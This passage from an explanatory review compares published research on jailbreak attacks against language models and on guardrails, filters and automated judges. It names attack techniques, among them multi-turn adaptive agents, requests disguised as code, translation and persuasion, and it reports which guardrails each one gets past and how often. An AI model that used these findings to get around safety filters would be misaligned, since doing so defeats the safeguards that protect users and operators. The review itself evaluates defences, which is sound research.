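Wu, Li and colleagues also tried ten existing jailbreak methods on the three Llama 3 models. When attackers rewrote requests in another style, the repaired models gave unsafe answers less than 10% of the time, compared with 30% to 60% for Meta's own aligned model. Persuasion worked better, and one kind still drew unsafe answers from the repaired coding and maths models 25% to 45% of the time, compared with about 60% for Meta's model.

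The near-zero rates for two other attacks are less reliable. The researchers scored them by searching the answers for phrases typical of a refusal, including "However" and "do not". Many harmful answers also contain those words, and this method would count such answers as refusals.

Neither repair has been tested against an attacker who knows how it works. All ten jailbreaks existed before EnchTable. One adjusts its prompts over several rounds, but it was not designed to exploit the safety vector. In this study, the fine-tuner is also honest, and only the users are hostile.

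Yang, Tao and colleagues tested a hostile fine-tuner who trained the five models on nothing but 100 harmful examples. The models then answered 42% of the main set of harmful questions on average, and the repair reduced this to 0.9%. But this fine-tuner did not prepare for the repair. The repair leaves the last third of the network unchanged, and the researchers acknowledge that untouched later layers can undo alignment restored in earlier ones. DataSentinel, by contrast, assumes an attacker who has everything except a secret string.

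Like a filter, even a repair that passed such a test would protect only models whose operators chose to apply it. A company that offers fine-tuning as a service can repair every model before giving customers access, but someone who deliberately removes an open model's refusals has no reason to restore them.

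## What the 2026 surveys measured about jailbreak defences

Researchers who propose a defence usually test it themselves, on models and questions they choose, so the published results are hard to compare. Two SoK papers at S&P in 2026 evaluated many methods using common tests. Wang and colleagues compared guardrails, and *SoK: Robustness in Large Language Models against Jailbreak Attacks* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared attacks, defences and the automated judges that score them.

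### Six ways to classify a guardrail

Wang and colleagues sorted more than 40 published guardrails on six dimensions.

| Dimension | Options |
|---|---|
| Stage | Acts before the model reads the prompt, while it works, or after it answers |
| Technique | Uses fixed rules, a statistical classifier or another language model |
| Scope | Examines single words, a whole prompt or answer, or the conversation |
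| Reaction | Inspects the input as it stands, or alters it to break a disguise |
| Access | Needs the model's internals, or works with closed-box access |
| Explanation | Gives reasons for its verdict, or gives none |

For example, Anthropic's earlier pair of classifiers uses language models to examine the whole prompt before the model runs and the whole answer afterwards, without altering either.

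A guardrail's access to the model it protects affects security as well as convenience. GradientCuff, a guardrail that reads the protected model's internals, cut the success rate of the hardest attack from 91% to 64% on Meta's Llama 3 8B. On Vicuna 13B, an older model with weaker alignment, the same attack still succeeded 93% of the time with GradientCuff in place. Wang and colleagues think such guardrails depend on the alignment of the model they protect.

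### Security, efficiency and utility

The survey evaluates guardrails on security, efficiency and utility. It measures security by the attack success rate and the share of attacks that the guardrail itself lets through, efficiency by the added delay and GPU memory, and utility by the false positive rate.

Wang and colleagues tested nine guardrails, four of them in two versions, against nine attacks on Llama 3 8B and Vicuna 13B. GPT-4o scored each answer from 1 to 5, and only a 5 counted as a successful attack. To measure false positives, they used 805 ordinary instructions and 1,000 harmless prompts that look harmful.

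The table shows some of the results. The last column ranks all 13 versions by an average of five scores, two for security, two for efficiency and one for utility.

| Guardrail | What it checks | Attack success, Llama 3 | Attack success, Vicuna | Overall rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 23.7% | 64.9% | |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt | 13.5% | 15.6% | 13 |
| GuardReasoner | Prompt and answer | 14.1% | 19.2% | 11 |
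| WildGuard | Prompt and answer | 15.8% | 22.5% | 4 |
| SelfDefend (intent version) | Prompt | 15.0% | 19.9% | 3 |
| Prompt Guard | Prompt | 16.3% | 34.3% | 1 |
| Llama Guard | Prompt and answer | 22.5% | 50.3% | 2 |
| SmoothLLM | Answers to altered prompts | 30.3% | 53.7% | 12 |

GuardReasoner, which writes out its reasoning before giving a verdict, was the most secure guardrail, but its prompt-checking version ranked last overall because it was slow and used the most memory. Prompt Guard, a small classifier from Meta, ranked first largely because it uses almost no resources. It stopped every human-written jailbreak but let through 94% to 100% of the attacks in five of the nine groups.

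The ranking therefore depends heavily on the weight given to computing power. If a company ignored computing power and weighted security and utility equally, the versions of GuardReasoner and WildGuard that check the answer would come first and second, and Prompt Guard would fall to fourth.

Wang and colleagues single out the intent version of SelfDefend as balanced, with false positives as its main weakness. This version uses a second language model to summarise what the user wants, then judges that summary. Five of the survey's six authors also helped invent SelfDefend. The published scores support ranking it highly only if low overhead matters a good deal.

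Success rates also varied widely between attacks, which the averages don't show. X-Teaming, in which several AI agents plan a conversation and adapt it to the replies, succeeded at least 85% of the time on Llama 3 against every guardrail except GradientCuff. Without X-Teaming, the average success rate against the prompt-checking GuardReasoner would be under 4%, compared with 15% for the unguarded model. SmoothLLM's poor result comes mostly from another multi-turn attack, ActorAttack, whose success rate rose from 23% to 89% when SmoothLLM was switched on.

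The version of Llama Guard that checks only prompts blocked about 30% of attacks on Llama 3, but it lowered the attack success rate by just one percentage point. Most of the attacks it blocked would have failed anyway, because Llama 3 would have refused them or given an answer that scored below 5.

Only three of the nine attacks adapted to the guarded system. The others used fixed prompts or prompts tailored to the model alone, so their low success rates are weak evidence of how well an attacker who knows about the guardrail would do.

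### Why false positives matter

Suppose a service receives one million prompts, of which 1,000 are harmful. Its filter catches 90% of the harmful ones and wrongly blocks 1% of the rest:

- harmful prompts blocked: 1,000 × 0.90 = 900
- harmless prompts blocked: 999,000 × 0.01 = 9,990
- share of blocks that are correct: 900 / (900 + 9,990) = about 8%.

More than nine out of ten blocked users did nothing wrong. Catching every harmful prompt would raise the share of correct blocks to only about 9%, while cutting the false positive rate to 0.1% would raise it to 47%.

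Some of the tested guardrails wrongly blocked far more than 1% of harmless prompts. GradientCuff blocked 8.3% of the ordinary instructions. At that rate, only about 1% of the blocks in the example would be correct. Another version of SelfDefend blocked 22.1% of the harmless prompts chosen to look harmful, but it would block a smaller share of normal traffic, where few harmless prompts look harmful.

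Checking the model's answer along with the prompt made guardrails less likely to block harmless requests that look harmful, such as a parent's question about toxic fumes. WildGuard blocked more than 10% of such requests when it checked only the prompt, and less than 5% when it also checked the answer. Checking the answer adds delay, because the guardrail has to wait for the model to finish.

### Security Cube

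Xu and colleagues found that 20 of 28 earlier studies evaluated jailbreaks only by their success rate. They object that an attack may succeed in one run and fail in the next, and that two attacks with the same rate may exploit different weaknesses and so need different defences. A defence can also score well by making a model give safe but useless answers.

Their alternative, Security Cube, has separate measures for attacks, defences and judges. For attacks, it adds these to the success rate:

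- stability, or how much the result varies when the attack is repeated
- transfer, or how well prompts made for one model work on another, and how evenly success is spread across models
- depth of disruption, or how far a model's internal activations differ between successful and failed attacks
- overhead, or the text processed and time taken.

Xu and colleagues ran 13 attacks on ten models, using 200 harmful goals from HarmBench, a public test set. Four of the most successful attacks look quite different once the other measures are included. Text is counted in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The cost and stability figures come from separate, smaller tests.

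| Attack | Average success | Range across models | Variation on repeats | Tokens per goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReNeLLM | 67% | 0–91% | 0.44 | 5,682 |
| ActorBreaker | 61% | 25–80% | 0.15 | 81,789 |
| LLM-Adaptive | 58% | 0–99% | 0.03 | 444,005 |
| CodeAttacker | 55% | 28–80% | 0.06 | 889 |

LLM-Adaptive and CodeAttacker had similar average success rates, but LLM-Adaptive used about 500 times as many tokens. LLM-Adaptive succeeded at least 91% of the time on six models and at most 5% of the time on the other four. A company that uses one of those four faces little risk from LLM-Adaptive and more from CodeAttacker, which succeeded at least 28% of the time on every model.

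Two of the new measures need care. Variation is a standard deviation, so an attack that fails every time looks as stable as one that always works. The measure of how evenly success is spread is

Σ (success rate on one model / sum of the rates on all models)²,

where the sum runs over all ten models. It equals 0.10 if an attack works equally well on all ten and 1 if it works on only one. LLM-Adaptive scored 0.16 and CodeAttacker 0.11, a small gap for such different patterns. The range is easier to interpret.

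OpenAI's o1-mini was the most resistant model, with an average attack success rate of 17%, ahead of Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 23% and Gemini 2.0 Flash at 24%. Newer models were not always more resistant. Qwen3-235B, from 2025, averaged 62%, the same as Mistral 7B from 2023. Even the resistant models had serious gaps. The ReNeLLM attack succeeded against Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost 80% of the time.

HarmBench was already public when developers trained the newer models, so those models might have learned its questions. To check this, Xu and colleagues trained two older models on HarmBench. Attack success against them on the benchmark fell to 32%, still well above the 20% for o1-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the same comparison. Exposure to the questions can therefore explain some of the improvement, but probably not all of it.

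### Defences and judges in Security Cube

Security Cube scores a defence by the proportion of successful attacks it removes:

(success rate without the defence − success rate with it) / success rate without it.

A defence that cuts attack success from 80% to 20% scores 75%, even though one attack in five still works.

Xu and colleagues tested five defences on Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B. The best was Hidden State Guard, which looks for signs of an attack in the model's internal activations. For 11 of the 13 attacks, it stopped at least 96% of otherwise successful attempts on both models. It was much weaker against MultiJail, which translates requests into other languages, and against the multi-turn attack ActorBreaker, where it stopped 32% on Mistral and 46% on Llama.

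SelfReminder adds safety instructions to the text the model reads before each conversation. It prevented 62% to 100% of otherwise successful jailbreaks on Llama, depending on the attack, but 0% to 78% on Mistral. Like GradientCuff, it seems to work best on a model that is already well aligned.

Aligner, which rewrites the model's answers, added about 30 seconds and made some correct answers wrong. Xu and colleagues conclude that fixing outputs is inefficient and that early detection is better. The evidence that fixing outputs is inefficient is thin, because Aligner was the only defence of its kind in the test, and a filter can block a bad answer without rewriting it.

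The survey also has a gap in how it measures utility. It tests whether a defended model can still do tasks such as mathematics and logic problems. These tasks don't look dangerous, so a filter that blocked every question about household chemicals could still get a perfect score.

The researchers compared seven automated judges, which decide whether an attack succeeded, with human labels on 300 examples. The most accurate judge uses several AI agents to assess each answer, and the overall attack success rate it measured was within 0.34 percentage points of the human one. Llama Guard was off by 8.33 points but ran 47 times faster. A simple yes-or-no judge was off by 11.66 points. Some judges misclassified answers that opened with an agreeable word such as "sure" or presented harmful content as fiction.

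A judge can show a small gap in the overall rate and still be inaccurate, because opposite errors cancel. For example, it might count 30 failures as successes and 30 successes as failures. The multi-agent judge also did very well on a measure of individual verdicts, so its result is more convincing.

### Where the surveys agree and differ

Both surveys found that multi-turn attacks are a major weakness, that no defence was best on every measure, and that checking prompts can add little overhead. Wang and colleagues give better evidence on false positives, and Xu and colleagues cover more attacks and many more models.

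The two surveys often report different results, even where their tests overlap. On unguarded Llama 3 8B, MultiJail succeeded 4.4% of the time in Wang and colleagues' survey and 47% in Xu and colleagues'. ActorAttack, which the second survey calls ActorBreaker, succeeded 23% of the time in the first and 68% in the second. The first survey used only Bengali prompts for MultiJail and a fixed set of prompts for ActorAttack, and the surveys used different harmful questions and scoring rules. These differences may explain most of the gap, but neither survey tested which of them matters.

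Llama Guard gave Llama 3 little protection in the first survey. In the second, it blocked more than 90% of otherwise successful attempts for five attacks and none for two others. A company choosing a guardrail would do better to run its own tests than to rely on either survey's average.

### Jailbreaks against complete systems

Attack papers often test a model without the filters that would surround it in a product. *Jailbreaking Attacks vs. Content Safety Filters* (Xin, Chen and colleagues, ACL 2026 proceedings) added filters on prompts and answers. The study ran ten attacks on seven models with six filters, using 417 harmful requests and 417 harmless ones on matching topics.

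Some attacks with high success rates were easy to detect. One that succeeded against GPT-4 Turbo 97% of the time never got past OpenAI's moderation filter. Other attacks evaded the filter more often. CodeChameleon, which disguises requests as programming tasks, succeeded against GPT-4o 71% of the time without a filter. OpenAI's filter missed 41% of CodeChameleon's attempts, Llama Guard missed 13%, and OpenAI's reasoning model o3, used as a filter, missed 2%.

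These figures show that a success rate measured on a model without filters can greatly overstate the danger to a filtered product. They are not success rates for the complete system, since the model may refuse what a filter misses.

Xin and colleagues conclude that nearly every attack can be detected by at least one of the six filters. However, a company that ran all six would also get the false positives from each. On requests without a jailbreak, o3 caught 99% of the harmful ones but wrongly flagged 14% of the harmless ones, and it took about seven seconds per example in a separate timing test. Llama Guard caught 96%, wrongly flagged 6%, and took 0.03 seconds.

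Prompt Guard, which Wang and colleagues ranked first, flagged every harmless request in Xin and colleagues' study. It has separate labels for jailbreaks and prompt injections, and Xin and colleagues counted either as harmful. This choice probably explains much of the difference between the two studies' results. Because Prompt Guard flagged the harmless requests too, its near-perfect detection in Xin and colleagues' study is no evidence that it can recognise an attack.

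Most of the attacks were not designed to evade filters. Crescendo, a multi-turn attack, rarely got past Llama Guard or o3, but X-Teaming, which adapted to the guarded system, got past nearly every guardrail in Wang and colleagues' tests. The ACL results are therefore good evidence that the success rates in attack papers are too high, but weak evidence that filters would stop an attacker who prepares for them.

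### How attack papers count success

A high reported success rate can also come from lenient scoring. *GuidedBench* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 37 jailbreak studies and found that most scored answers by keywords, as *EnchTable* did for two of its attacks. This method can count a vague or garbled answer as a success just because the model didn't refuse.

GuidedBench instead gives the judge a checklist for each of 200 harmful questions, with about four items that a useful answer would need. The score is

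(checklist items in the answer) / (all items on the checklist),

and the success rate is the average score. Some of the ten attacks tested had reported success rates above 90% in earlier work. Here the best averaged about 30%, and that was on only two open models. The best of the attacks tested on all five models averaged 20%.

The drop from 90% to 30% suggests that many "successful" answers would be of limited use to an attacker. It doesn't show that two-thirds of the reported successes were false, because GuidedBench uses revised questions and gives partial credit. A score of 30% could mean that 30% of answers were complete or that 60% were half complete.

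The errors of other judges are clearer. Of the failed answers that only rephrased the question, a keyword judge counted 88% as successes, HarmBench's AI judge counted 64%, and the checklist judge counted 5%. Some judges also missed harmful content when it came with safety warnings or a lot of irrelevant text.

For GuidedBench, Huang and colleagues had two experts label 700 answers. Their main AI judge agreed with the experts 97% and 95% of the time, which is good support for the method. But four of GuidedBench's five authors also wrote the guardrail survey, so GuidedBench is not a fully independent check on the survey.

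Multiplying the reductions from GuidedBench and the ACL study would not give a reliable estimate of the real risk. A vague answer may get past an output filter because it contains little harmful content, so the attempts that get through could be less useful than average.

### The age of the models

Vicuna 13B dates from 2023 and Llama 3 8B from 2024. Xu and colleagues included several models from 2025, such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released that February. The newest model attacked in the ACL study was a November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and the newest in GuidedBench was also from 2024.

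Neither survey tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 Neon, which the testing company Artificial Analysis ranked in November 2026 as the three strongest models. Claude Fable 5.2 came out about 21 months after Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

The surveys' success rates can't be applied directly to these models, and it is hard to predict whether they would be too high or too low. Better alignment made some old attacks almost useless within two years. But attackers can use newer models to write and adapt their prompts, and the X-Teaming attack that got past nearly every guardrail ran on Qwen2.5-32B, an open model from 2024.
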